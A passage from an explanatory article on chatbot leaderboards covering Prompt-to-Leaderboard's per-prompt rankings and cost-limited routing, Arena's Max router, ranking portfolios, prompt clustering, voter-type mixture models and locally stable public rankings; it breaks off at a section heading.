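Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can study disagreement that isn't caused by people asking different things. The median participant made 67 comparisons, enough to start separating a person's lasting preferences from occasional inconsistency. But most of the answers come from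 one model instructed to vary the values it expressed, so the collection can't be used to rank competing assistants.

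## How does Prompt-to-Leaderboard rank models for a single prompt?

A programmer may want to know which chatbot is best at SQL, a language for querying databases. Only about 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about SQL, according to Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total. Even that estimate is optimistic, because 5,000 votes spread evenly over the 130 chatbots in their data would leave each score with a margin of error of nearly 80 points either way.

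If SQL's share of votes has stayed the same, Arena's 9.2 million votes now include about 55,000 on SQL. But there would still be too few votes on narrower questions, such as how to speed up slow queries in one particular database program. To get around this shortage, Frick and colleagues built Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L), a language model trained on Arena's votes. It takes a prompt and outputs a score for every chatbot on that prompt. It can do this for prompts nobody has voted on because it draws on votes about similar ones.

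### A score that changes with the prompt

In Arena's pooled ranking, chatbots A and B have fixed scores a and b. P2L replaces each of these numbers with a function of the prompt, z:

P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(z) − a(z)))

For any one prompt, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose P2L gives two chatbots, X and Y, these scores, converted to Arena's scale:

| Prompt | Score of X | Score of Y | Chance that X beats Y |
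|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix this SQL query" | 1,320 | 1,250 | 60% |
| "Write a birthday poem for my aunt" | 1,240 | 1,310 | 40% |

If half the votes were on SQL and half on poems, a pooled ranking would show X and Y as equal, even though each model leads by 70 points on one of the two prompts.

As on Arena's boards, only the gap between two scores in the same ranking is meaningful, so the table doesn't show that X is better at SQL than at poems.

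### Training on 1.5 million votes

Frick and colleagues started with language models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions. These ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Such a model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next word. The researchers replaced this layer with one that had a single output for each chatbot and started from random values. They then trained the modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 chatbots, going through the votes once.

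Each vote supplies a prompt, the names of the two chatbots and the visitor's choice. Suppose P2L gives X a 60% chance on the SQL prompt, but the visitor picks Y. The penalty, calculated as in Arena's fitting procedure, is 0.92, compared with 0.51 if X had won. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower X's score on this prompt and raise Y's. The adjustment is larger when P2L gave the winner a lower chance.

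Prompt-to-Leaderboard uses the same parameters for every prompt, so adjusting them after a vote on one SQL prompt also changes the scores for other prompts it represents similarly. A vote on a prompt about one database program can therefore improve the ranking for a prompt about another. A category leaderboard uses only votes from its own category.

P2L uses only the prompt to predict how well each chatbot's answers will do, so it can rank all 130 chatbots on a new prompt without anyone paying for 130 answers. A reward model, which developers use to train chatbots, instead scores a particular answer regardless of which chatbot wrote it.

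### Ties and "both bad" votes

To use ties and "both bad" votes as well, Frick and colleagues extended the formula. They imagine an extra, bad chatbot whose score is always zero and measure the real ones against it. If A and B have scores a and b on a prompt, let u = e^a and v = e^b. Then

P(A wins) = u / (u + λv + 1)

P(B wins) = v / (v + λu + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + u + v)

P(tie) = 1 − the sum of the other three

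For each prompt, P2L outputs the scores and λ, which is at least 1. When λ is 1, the first three probabilities add up to 1 and ties are impossible. A larger λ makes ties more likely and wins less likely.

The table below applies these formulas with λ = 1.5 to two made-up prompts. Model A is twice as strong as model B on both prompts, but both models are a tenth as strong on the hard prompt as on the easy one.

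| Prompt | u | v | A wins | B wins | Both bad | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 3 | 52% | 23% | 10% | 15% |
| Hard | 0.6 | 0.3 | 29% | 14% | 53% | 4% |

On both prompts, A wins slightly more than twice as often as B. An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking would be almost the same for the two prompts, although visitors reject both answers to the hard prompt more than half the time. The extended version captures this difference, so its scores give some indication of absolute quality, at least by the standards of Arena's visitors. Someone choosing a chatbot for a task where a bad answer has serious consequences may care more about absolute quality than about which chatbot usually wins.

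### Combining the rankings for many prompts

Few people want a chatbot for only one prompt. A company with a file of its customers' requests can run P2L on each request and combine the results. P2L predicts the win rate for every pair of chatbots on each request. The company then averages each pair's win rates over all the requests and fits one Bradley–Terry model to the averages.

Suppose the company has three SQL requests for every poem. X's average win rate against Y is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, a lead of 35 points. A company with mostly poems would get the opposite order. Each company can use its own prompt mix instead of Arena's, without collecting any votes. Averaging win rates does flatten the combined ranking, because the ranking is meant to match what real votes on the same prompts would produce.

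Frick and colleagues suggest that a company could use this method to check whether switching models would make things worse for some customers. A language model sorts the company's prompts into topics, and P2L ranks the chatbots within each. In their example, the largest version of P2L predicted how several OpenAI models would do against the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It gave o1-mini a 69% chance of winning on arithmetic but 47% on suspenseful horror stories. For a later version of ChatGPT-4o, the figures were 45% and 62%.

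The researchers tested the combined rankings for Chinese prompts and for mathematics by measuring how much their predicted win rates differed from those of rankings fitted to real votes. With 100 to 250 prompts from a category, P2L came about as close to the ranking fitted to real votes as a ranking fitted to thousands of other real votes from the same category. The remaining difference was around 0.025 for Chinese and 0.015 for mathematics.

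This is a good result, but the test was easy in one respect. P2L's training data included many votes on Chinese and mathematical prompts, so the test doesn't show that P2L can recover the ranking for something as rare as SQL. The test also checks only the average over a category, so P2L would have passed even if it had output the overall mathematics ranking for every mathematics prompt.

### Choosing a chatbot under a cost limit

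A router sends each prompt to the model expected to answer it best. If cost doesn't matter, a router using P2L can simply pick the model with the highest score for the prompt. With a cost limit, it may do better to divide its choices between two models.

Suppose P2L predicts the following for one prompt:

| Chatbot | Win rate against typical opponents | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 1.0 cents |
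| Medium | 60% | 0.5 cents |
| Small | 50% | 0.2 cents |

With a limit of 0.6 cents per answer on average, the router could always use the medium chatbot and win 60% of the time. Using the large and small chatbots half the time each would cost 0.6 cents on average and also win 60% of the time. The best plan is to use the large chatbot with 20% probability and the medium one with 80%, which costs the same 0.6 cents on average but wins 62% of the time.

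The router finds the probabilities that give the highest expected win rate without exceeding the cost limit. This is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. With a single cost limit, the solution never needs more than two chatbots. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so money saved on an easy prompt can't pay for a stronger chatbot on a hard one.

Frick and colleagues prove that the plan with the highest win rate also gives the router the highest Bradley–Terry score, because a higher score always means a higher win rate against a fixed set of opponents. The same relation lets them estimate where a router would rank before they enter it on the leaderboard. If all opponents were equally strong, for example, a 62% win rate would put the router 85 points above them. Both the plan and the estimate depend on the accuracy of P2L's predictions.

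The researchers tried this on Arena with seven chatbots, ranging from Gemini 1.5 Flash to o1-mini, and six budgets, one of them unlimited. The router got better scores for the money than the single chatbots, both overall and in creative writing. But they estimated each chatbot's cost from the average length of its answers, so the budgets don't account for prompts that need unusually long answers.

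### What the router gained on Arena

Frick and colleagues first tested P2L on 41,507 held-out votes involving 34 widely used chatbots. The pooled ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than a guess that gave every outcome the same chance. P2L's improvement over the pooled ranking was several times larger than the pooled ranking's improvement over that guess. Larger versions of P2L predicted votes better, as did versions trained on more votes.

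Some of this improvement doesn't help with choosing a chatbot. The penalties in the researchers' chart are well above 0.693, the penalty for treating two outcomes as equally likely, so the test evidently counted ties and "both bad" votes as separate outcomes. P2L can predict that visitors will probably reject both answers to a very hard prompt, which a pooled ranking can't do. Predicting such votes lowers the penalty but doesn't show which chatbot is better.

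A live test on Arena avoids this problem. The researchers entered routers based on four sizes of P2L as if each were a chatbot. Each router could choose from 34 chatbots, with no cost limit. Visitors cast 8,616 votes comparing the routers' answers with those of other models. The best router scored 1389 and reached first place in January 2025. The best single chatbot available to it, Google's Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1364.

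A 25-point lead means the router would win about 54% of votes against Gemini-exp-1206. The true gain may be smaller. Each router had about 2,150 votes on average, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. If all four were equally good, picking the highest score would also add about 8 points by chance. The best router used the version with 1.5 billion parameters, and Frick and colleagues say that chance could explain its lead over the larger ones. But all four routers scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, so there was probably some gain.

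The best router's lead over the best single chatbot was larger, at 51 points, when the researchers compared each competitor's score in its worst category. On the same prompts, a 51-point lead would mean winning about 57% of votes. That percentage is only a rough guide here, because the two may have had different worst categories.

The router with 7 billion parameters picked a wide range of chatbots. The table shows how often it picked some of them for three kinds of prompt.

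| Chatbot | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 (Google) | 14% | 30% | 37% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 31% | 18% | 2% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 15% | 28% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental (Google) | 11% | 7% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-4o, November 2024 (OpenAI) | 1% | 2% | 16% |

These results suggest that people lost little, on average, by using one chatbot for everything. Out of 100 visitors comparing the best router's answer with one from Gemini-exp-1206, about 46 would have preferred Gemini's, partly because the router sometimes chose Gemini itself. If it did so for a quarter of prompts, its answers to the other three quarters would have won about 55% of the time. Someone who mostly asked for the kinds of things Gemini did worst would have lost more.

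For a developer, the same gain looks large. On the November 2026 board, 25 points separate first place from eighth.

The gain also underestimates what a single ranking hides, because a router benefits only from the differences it predicts correctly. The gain is measured in votes, and a router trained on votes will pick chatbots whose answers people like, including answers they like for their length or formatting.

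A test on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, suggests that P2L learned more than that. For each question, the researchers used the answer of the chatbot that P2L ranked highest. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 59.3, above every chatbot in the pool, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version matched or beat the best of them. Under several price limits, P2L also matched or beat the best affordable chatbot. A score based on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a narrow win would be weak evidence by itself. Still, P2L's performance on correctness is notable because it had learned from people's preferences and wasn't trained on these questions.

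### Why broad task groups explain so little

P2L's success seems to conflict with Moondra and colleagues' finding that separate rankings for each task predicted votes hardly better than the pooled ranking. They tested the rankings on the same votes used to fit them, which should, if anything, have made the task rankings look better than they were. It is therefore unclear why a router would gain from knowing the prompt.

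One reason is that P2L makes much finer distinctions. The router sent only 31% of mathematics prompts to the chatbot it chose most often. A single ranking for mathematics averages over geometry and arithmetic, and over school exercises and research problems, so many of the differences cancel out. P2L can also detect the language of a prompt, which task groups don't account for.

A router can also benefit from differences between chatbots that barely improve vote predictions, because it picks the best of many chatbots for each prompt. Suppose ten chatbots are equally good overall, but each one's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points. A router that knew these variations perfectly would always pick the highest-scoring chatbot and, on average, score about 31 points higher than any single chatbot. The same knowledge would reduce the average penalty for predicting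 votes only from 0.693 to 0.690, a change too small to notice on a chart of prediction errors.

The two findings are compatible, since broad task groups may improve predictions very little even when the prompt contains enough information for a gain of 25 points. P2L's much larger improvement on held-out votes probably comes from finer topics, language and its ability to predict ties and "both bad" votes, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

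### How much can a prompt reveal?

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five collections of questions and found that P2L had no advantage over simpler routers. An advantage would be expected if P2L's language model picked up subtle signs of which chatbot will do well. The study used its own implementation of P2L and trained the routers on whether answers were correct instead of on votes.

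The chatbots P2L chose answered 76.5% of the questions correctly on average. The best method reached 77.0%, and a much simpler one, k-nearest neighbours, also reached 77.0% when rounded. It finds the most similar questions in the training data and picks the chatbot that did best on them.

Lu and colleagues then gave eight of the routers, again including P2L, about 13 times as many training questions for one of the collections. They also used a larger language model and trained all of it instead of only the final part. Their average accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, to 69.4%. The nearest-neighbour method, with the same added data and larger model but without that extra training, also reached 69.4%.

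All the routers performed far worse than a perfect one that knew in advance which chatbots would answer correctly. On the five collections, even the best router setup fell 11 to 29 percentage points short. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which chatbots are strong overall. On questions that few chatbots could answer, the routers they examined still chose the strongest chatbots about as often as usual, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool.

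That comparison probably overstates how much a better router could gain. If nine chatbots guess independently on a question with four options, there is a 92% chance that at least one is right, and the perfect router is scored as if it had chosen that one. To check for luck, Lu and colleagues had the chatbots answer each question ten times and counted the majority result. The perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But this check misses lucky guesses that a chatbot repeats every time, and a router couldn't predict from the question which chatbot will make them.

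*LLMRouterBench* (2026) came to similar conclusions after testing ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 sets of questions. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

Neither comparison used human votes, so they don't contradict P2L's result on Arena. It may be easier to predict from the prompt which answer people will like than which will be correct. Someone who asks for a poem will probably enjoy one from a chatbot that usually writes good poems, but whether a chatbot makes a mistake in a calculation can depend on details that only appear once it starts working on it. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest giving routers the beginning of each chatbot's attempt as well as the question.

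### Arena's later router, Max

Arena launched a router called Max as a product in February 2026. *Introducing Max* says the router is based on more than 5 million votes. One version scored 1500 and ranked first overall and in coding, mathematics and expert prompts. That version was code-named "theta-hat" when visitors compared its answers with those of other models. "Theta-hat" is how mathematicians read θ̂, the symbol that Frick and colleagues use for P2L's estimated scores, but the announcement doesn't mention P2L or explain how Max works.

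Another version of Max, which takes speed into account, scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. The five-point drop means losing less than one extra vote in a hundred, so most people would probably accept it for the added speed. On fixed benchmarks, which Arena hadn't specifically tuned it for, Max only matched the leading models.

In May 2026 Arena extended Max to web search, images and web page design, and made it the default in its ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that, for questions about images, Max sent 62% of prompts to one OpenAI model. Arena attributes a 12-point gain to Max's choices for the other 38%. Overall, Max was 3 points ahead of the best single model, which means winning 50.4% of votes, and it answered more than 20 seconds faster. It came second in both image-editing contests.

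The gain from routing therefore depends heavily on the task and on which models are available. Max's three-point gain is far smaller than P2L's 25, but Max was also designed to be fast, and a router built only for quality might have done better. Arena compared Max with the models available when it last trained the router, so newer models may since have overtaken it. Arena also trained Max on votes from its own site and tested it there, so a company whose users differ from Arena's visitors can't assume it would see the same benefit.

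Arena has kept its hand-made categories alongside the router. In June 2026, after analysing more than 250,000 prompts, it added categories for different kinds of web development.

### The person, the newcomer and the single prompt

P2L adjusts its ranking to the prompt but not to the person who typed it. If two people ask "How does photosynthesis work?", P2L gives them the same ranking, even if one likes short answers and the other likes long ones. More training data would only bring P2L closer to the average win rate among everyone who asks this question, which may not match either person's preferences.

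The wording of a prompt sometimes shows what its writer prefers. Someone who adds "in two sentences" wants a short answer, for example, and people who write in a certain style may share other preferences that P2L can learn.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* mentions personalised rankings based on a user's earlier prompts, so a person who often asks about SQL would get a ranking suited to SQL. Two people with identical prompt histories would get identical rankings, even if they had disagreed in every vote. To reflect their tastes, a system would need data on how they voted or what they like.

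P2L has one output for each chatbot in its training data, so a chatbot released later has no score until visitors have voted on it and someone has retrained P2L. Even then, there may be few votes on a particular kind of prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes in November 2026, of which only about 26 would be on SQL if SQL made up its usual share. The other votes can help estimate how good Carbon is in general, but they provide little evidence on whether it is unusually good or bad at SQL.

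P2L's ranking for any one prompt is also very hard to check. To confirm a 25-point lead between two chatbots, researchers would need about 750 people to compare them on that prompt before the margin of error shrank to the size of the lead. Arena normally gets one vote per prompt. Researchers can check whether the predictions are right on average, for example whether chatbots win 60% of the time across all the prompts where P2L gives them a 60% chance. But predictions that pass this test could still be wrong about many individual prompts, because the errors can cancel out.

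The comparison by Lu and colleagues suggests that this happens. On one of their collections, some pairs of leading routers chose different chatbots for up to 70% of the questions. Yet two routers typically differed in accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, because the questions that only one of them got right were split roughly evenly between the two. A user who saw only one router's choice could not tell that an equally accurate router would have picked another chatbot.

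## Would a few rankings serve better than one?

A leaderboard could publish a few rankings, each for a group of votes that largely agree, as a middle course between one ranking for everybody and P2L's ranking for each prompt. Moondra and colleagues report that five rankings are enough for nearly all of Arena's votes, but a set of random rankings would do about as well on their measure. Better methods for finding groups need more information about each prompt or person than Arena usually has.

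### Covering votes with a portfolio

Moondra and colleagues call a small set of rankings a portfolio. Suppose a visitor votes for model A over model B. A ranking covers this vote if B's chance of winning under that ranking was at most λ. With λ = 0.35, A's chance must have been at least 65%, which takes a lead of about 108 points on Arena's scale. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. They aim to find the smallest portfolio that covers a chosen share ν of the votes.

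Trying every combination of rankings would take too long, so the researchers use a greedy algorithm. At each step, it picks the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered, and it stops when the covered votes reach the share ν.

The table shows six votes and three candidate rankings, which list the models from best to worst. Neighbouring models are 120 points apart, so at λ = 0.35 a ranking covers every vote whose winner it places above the loser.

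| Vote | Ranking B, A, C | Ranking A, B, C | Ranking C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | Covers | Covers | – |
| B beats C | Covers | Covers | – |
| B beats A | Covers | – | Covers |
| B beats A | Covers | – | Covers |
| A beats B | – | Covers | – |
| C beats A | – | – | Covers |

The algorithm starts with B, A, C, which covers four votes. Each of the other two rankings covers one of the two remaining votes, so the algorithm needs all three rankings to cover all six votes. With ν set at 80%, it would stop after two rankings, which cover five of the six votes.

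But the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A would have covered all six votes without the first ranking. The greedy algorithm can therefore miss the smallest portfolio, although its portfolio is larger by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of votes. Integer programming can find the smallest portfolio but is slow, so Moondra and colleagues used an approximation of it. The approximation needed four rankings at λ = 0.5, where the greedy algorithm needed five, but seven at λ = 0.1, where the greedy algorithm needed six.

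The two rankings that cover all six votes are opposites, which points to a flaw in the measure. Any ranking without tied scores, together with its reverse, covers every decisive vote at λ = 0.5, because one of the two must place the winner above the loser. This is true even if all voters have the same tastes and their votes differ only by chance. If neighbouring models are 1,000 points apart, such a pair covers every decisive vote even at λ = 0.01.

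### Why five rankings cover 96% of the votes

At λ = 0.35, the greedy algorithm found five rankings that together cover over 96% of the decisive votes, while the pooled ranking covers 21%. Moondra and colleagues conclude that nearly all users belong to one of five "preference clusters". But they treat each vote as a separate user, and they count a vote as covered if any of the five rankings matches it after the outcome is known.

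Five random rankings would score about the same. One random ranking with very wide gaps covers about half of all votes. The chance that all five miss a given vote is 1 in 32, so together they would cover about 97% of votes.

Random rankings with wide gaps would also cover as many votes at a strict λ as at a lenient one. The published portfolios come close to this pattern. They needed five rankings to cover 95% of the votes at λ = 0.35 and only seven at λ = 0.05. At that stricter setting, a ranking must give the winner at least a 95% chance, and few votes between good chatbots can be that predictable.

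The five rankings come from Thai prompts, Dutch prompts about creativity, Japanese prompts about mathematics, Arabic prompts about code and Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge. A group needed only 50 votes to qualify, and rankings fitted to so few votes have wide gaps and an order that is largely due to chance. None of the five comes from English, Arena's largest language, so someone who wants help with a cover letter in English couldn't tell which to use.

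The pooled ranking's 21% is no sign of failure either, because coverage rewards overconfident rankings over accurate ones when models are closely matched.

### Six models in place of the top six

Someone who can subscribe to several chatbots may want a good set of models more than a set of rankings. Moondra and colleagues therefore also build portfolios of models. Each vote compares only two models, so the researchers have to estimate what the voter would have thought of the other 50.

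To do this, they weight their 389 rankings by how well each predicted the vote. A ranking that gave the winner a 90% chance counts nine times as much as one that gave it 10%. They then use the weighted rankings to calculate the chance that a third model would have been at least as good as the winner. In the main comparison, a model covers the vote if that chance is at least 80%.

On this measure, the top six models in the pooled ranking cover 21% of the votes. Six models chosen with integer programming cover 39%, which is the basis for the claim that a portfolio covers twice as many votes. Six chosen with the greedy algorithm cover 61%.

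These percentages can't all come from the same calculation. DeepSeek-R1 alone covers 29.5% of the votes in the greedy portfolio, but the pooled top six, which include it, reportedly cover only 20.9%. A set of models can't cover fewer votes than one of its members. The researchers probably judged each portfolio against a different set of rankings. If so, the comparison doesn't show that the chosen models would satisfy more people.

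There is still a good reason to choose a varied set. Three of the pooled top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone who dislikes one of them will probably dislike the others. Replacing two of these with models from other companies could give that person a better alternative, even if both replacements have lower average scores.

### What a fair test needs

To test a portfolio of rankings fairly, researchers need a rule that assigns each vote to a ranking before they look at the outcome. The rule could use the prompt's language, its wording or the same person's earlier votes. They then need held-out votes to check whether the assigned rankings predict those votes better than the pooled ranking does.

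Suppose everyone prefers X to Y 64% of the time. Two rankings, one with X ahead and one with Y ahead, cover all the votes at λ = 0.5 if the researchers can choose which ranking to apply to each vote after seeing it. If they have to choose beforehand, their best option is always to use the ranking with X ahead, which covers 64% of the votes. The second ranking then adds nothing, as it should when everyone has the same tastes.

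Moondra and colleagues could have run such a test by assigning held-out votes to rankings by language, but they report none.

### Grouping prompts by which models win

Prompts on the same topic can require different skills, so *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) groups prompts partly by which models do well on them.

The method starts with a text embedding of each prompt, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It also uses a few comparisons between models' answers to the prompt, seven by default. Each group of prompts has an average embedding as its centre and its own Bradley–Terry ranking. A prompt can belong partly to several groups, with shares that add up to 1.

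The shares start at random, and the method then repeats two steps:

1. It recalculates each group's centre and refits its ranking, giving each prompt a weight equal to its share in the group.
2. It recalculates each prompt's shares. A group gets a larger share if its centre is close to the prompt and its ranking predicts the prompt's comparisons well.

Suppose a prompt is equally close to two centres, but the first group's ranking has an average penalty of 0.55 on the prompt's comparisons and the second group's has 0.65. With the paper's default settings, the prompt would belong 73% to the first group and 27% to the second. The steps repeat until the shares and centres barely change, which took about 30 rounds.

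In one example, the method divided chemistry prompts between a group that mostly involved interpreting measurements and calculations and a group that mostly involved designing something under constraints. It also put some chemistry prompts together with prompts about materials, because both required predictions from simulations. (GPT-5.2 wrote these descriptions of the groups, and people checked them.)

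Wu and colleagues tested the method on three collections of questions, each with answers from 11 to 16 models. They used 80% of the questions to form the groups and the rest to test them. Fixed judging procedures scored the answers without human votes, so the groups can reflect what models are good at, but not what different people like.

For each test question, the researchers also gave the method the result of one comparison between two models' answers to that question. This helped the method match the question to groups. The table shows how much lower the average penalty on the other comparisons was with 30 groups than with a single pooled ranking.

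| Collection | Text only, grouped by meaning | Text only, evidence-calibrated | Text and one comparison, grouped by meaning | Text and one comparison, evidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 10.5% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 26.2% |
| RouterBench | 6.8% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 31.1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 21.0% |

Evidence-calibrated grouping beat grouping by meaning by 18 percentage points on average with the extra comparison, and by about 1 point with the text alone.

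The extra comparison helps partly because the test reuses the same answers. If model A's answer beats B's, the same answer is also more likely to beat C's. Among 11 to 16 models, between a quarter and a third of the remaining pairs include A or B. Predicting the other comparisons this way is legitimate, but it has limited use for someone choosing a chatbot, who would first have to get two answers to the same question and judge them.

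Wu and colleagues also report that the method beat groups based on the collections' own subject labels, such as the 57 subjects of the MMLU test, by about 18 points. Grouping by those labels barely improved on the pooled ranking, and on MMLU it made predictions worse. The method also beat P2L. But it had the benefit of an extra comparison, which P2L and the subject rankings did not.

A human vote would probably be less reliable than the judges' scores. When the researchers replaced the results of some of the extra comparisons with random results, the method's advantage shrank.

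### Finding hidden types of voter

Grouping prompts can't help two people who want different answers to the same prompt. They would need rankings for different types of voter. A mixture model tries to infer those types from the votes. It assumes that each person belongs to one of r hidden types, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, propose calculating each item's wins minus its losses for each voter, grouping voters with similar results, and then fitting a ranking to each group's votes. Counting by item makes voters easier to compare, because two voters may have judged many of the same models but few of the same pairs.

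The researchers prove that this method sorts nearly everyone correctly, given enough votes from each person. The number their proof requires grows roughly with the square of the number of types, so doubling the types roughly quadruples it. But this requirement is too conservative to be a practical guide. With two types, and the 50 models and 90,000 users that Arena had in January 2024, it would be about 500,000 votes per person.

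*Preference Completion* (2015) treats each person's tastes as a blend of r basic tastes instead of sorting people into types. It proves that, when people far outnumber items, learning their preferences requires at least about r votes from each person, ignoring constant factors, and that r times the square of a logarithm is enough. So few votes are needed because people with similar tastes provide information about one another. Aiyer and Shao don't assume any such similarity, so in their analysis only a person's own votes reveal that person's preferences.

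The number of votes needed to identify a voter's type depends on how much the types disagree. Suppose researchers already know that one type chooses X over Y 80% of the time and the other 20%. If they classify each person by the majority of their votes on this pair, they will be right 80% of the time after one vote, 90% after three and 94% after five. If the types instead choose X 60% and 40% of the time, reaching 90% accuracy takes about 40 votes. Votes on pairs where the types agree wouldn't help.

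Knowing which model a person chose last time can improve predictions of their new votes. In the divided population described earlier, it lowers the average penalty on new votes from 0.686 to 0.623, about a third of the gain from knowing each person's type. These predictions would pass the fair test because they use only votes cast beforehand.

Most of Arena's visitors don't vote often enough for this. An early public collection of Chatbot Arena votes, unlike the one Moondra and colleagues used, shows which votes came from the same user. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that only 115 of the collection's 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes. People with fewer votes are also hard to compare. If Arena drew pairs evenly from the 427 models on its November 2026 board, two people with three votes each would have no model in common about nine times out of ten.

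A site could ask people for more votes and choose the pairs that best separate the types. Haghtalab and colleagues, for a different purpose, simulated a method in which Arena users made a median of five comparisons each, and at most 45. Five comparisons would be enough to tell strongly opposed types apart, if real visitors were willing to make them.

### How many groups, and who chooses them?

Splitting votes among more rankings leaves fewer for each. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found this when it sorted prompts by topic, using a release of 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models. With 400 or more groups, the topics were more specific, but the confidence intervals were wider and more likely to overlap.

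The table estimates how much precision is lost by splitting a collection of that size, assuming equal groups and evenly matched models. The last column shows how much a group's true scores must typically differ from the pooled scores before a separate ranking is more accurate.

| Number of rankings | Votes per model in each | Margin of error | Difference needed to justify separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
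| 1 | 5,100 | 10 points | – |
| 5 | 1,020 | 21 points | 10 points |
| 30 | 170 | 52 points | 26 points |
| 400 | 13 | 190 points | 97 points |

Five rankings would be worthwhile even if the groups differed only modestly, but 400 would be worthwhile only if the differences were enormous. Partial pooling, which HUMAINE used, would reduce the precision lost by splitting the data.

Readers also need to know which ranking applies to them. They know what language they write in and whether they want help with code, but they can't look up which hidden group they belong to. Wu, Silwal and Zhang got the best results with 20 to 50 groups, which is too many for most people to compare by hand. Software could choose the ranking for them, but it would then work much like a router.

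A public table is therefore more useful with a few groups that people can recognise than with groups that predict votes slightly better. *Who Defines "Best"?* proposes letting readers define the evaluation, which would suit people whose needs don't match any of Arena's categories.

Freedom to choose the groups also makes it easier to pick a flattering result. Thirty rankings can have thirty different leaders, and each developer can advertise the ranking its model leads. A leaderboard could limit this by fixing its groups before counting votes and setting a minimum number of votes for each.

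Statistics can't determine which groups should have their own ranking. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between types of voter from chance variation within a type, but notes that finding lasting differences doesn't determine how much weight to give them. If one group consistently prefers confident answers that are wrong, a separate ranking would predict that group's votes more accurately but would be a worse guide to which assistant its members should use.

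## Can one public ranking represent users who disagree?

If a leaderboard publishes several rankings, readers have to work out which one applies to them. Haghtalab and colleagues instead keep a single public list and aim to order it so that people who try the first few models find one they like, even if their tastes are in the minority.

### Two populations with the same votes

Their paper opens with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the 60/40 population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The ten-group population has ten groups of equal size, each with its own order, from best to worst:

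| Groups 1 to 5 | Groups 6 to 10 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, f, d, e | a, d, e, f, c, b |
| c, b, d, f, e, a | a, d, e, f, b, c |
| c, d, a, f, b, e | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| a, e, b, f, d, c | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| b, e, d, f, a, c | a, c, d, f, e, b |

For any two models, 60% of users in each population prefer the one earlier in the alphabet. If each user votes once, on a random pair, the two populations produce the same voting totals. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models from a to f in both.

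Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the ten-group population, every user finds their favourite, because a is the favourite of 50% of users, b of 30% and c of 20%. In the 60/40 population, 40% of users have to choose among the three models they like least.

A site can tell the populations apart only if it collects several preferences from the same person. Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers e to f in the 60/40 population, but only half of them do in the ten-group population.

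### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow their fairness condition from *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017), a paper on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list.

The limit of 1/k comes from dividing the k places equally among the users. With 300 users and three places, each user's share is a hundredth of a place, so any 100 users who agree are entitled to one. In the 60/40 population, 120 of the 300 users (40%) prefer f to all of a, b and c. This is more than the limit of one third, so the list fails. Replacing c with f fixes the list, because it then contains everyone's favourite. Replacing c with d would not, because the same 40% would still prefer f to everything on the list.

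A ranking has to pass this test at every length k. The table shows the results for the pooled ranking of the 60/40 population. The last column gives the stability ratio, which is k times the largest share of users who prefer the same missing model. A ratio above 1 means the list fails.

| Top of the pooled ranking | Limit | Users who prefer f to the whole list | Stability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
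| a | 100% | 40% | 0.4 |
| a, b | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |
| a, b, c | 33% | 40% | 1.2 |
| a, b, c, d | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |

A site that knew only the voting totals could safely publish a, b and f, which passes in both populations. But in the ten-group population, this would replace the favourite of 20% of users with a model that everyone ranks fourth.

Some populations have no locally stable list of a given length. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) gives an example with lists of three, where the voters' preferences form cycles. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, prove that no method can guarantee a ratio much below 2 for every population. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore aim for a ratio that stays below some fixed number, whatever the users' preferences.

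### How the method fills the list

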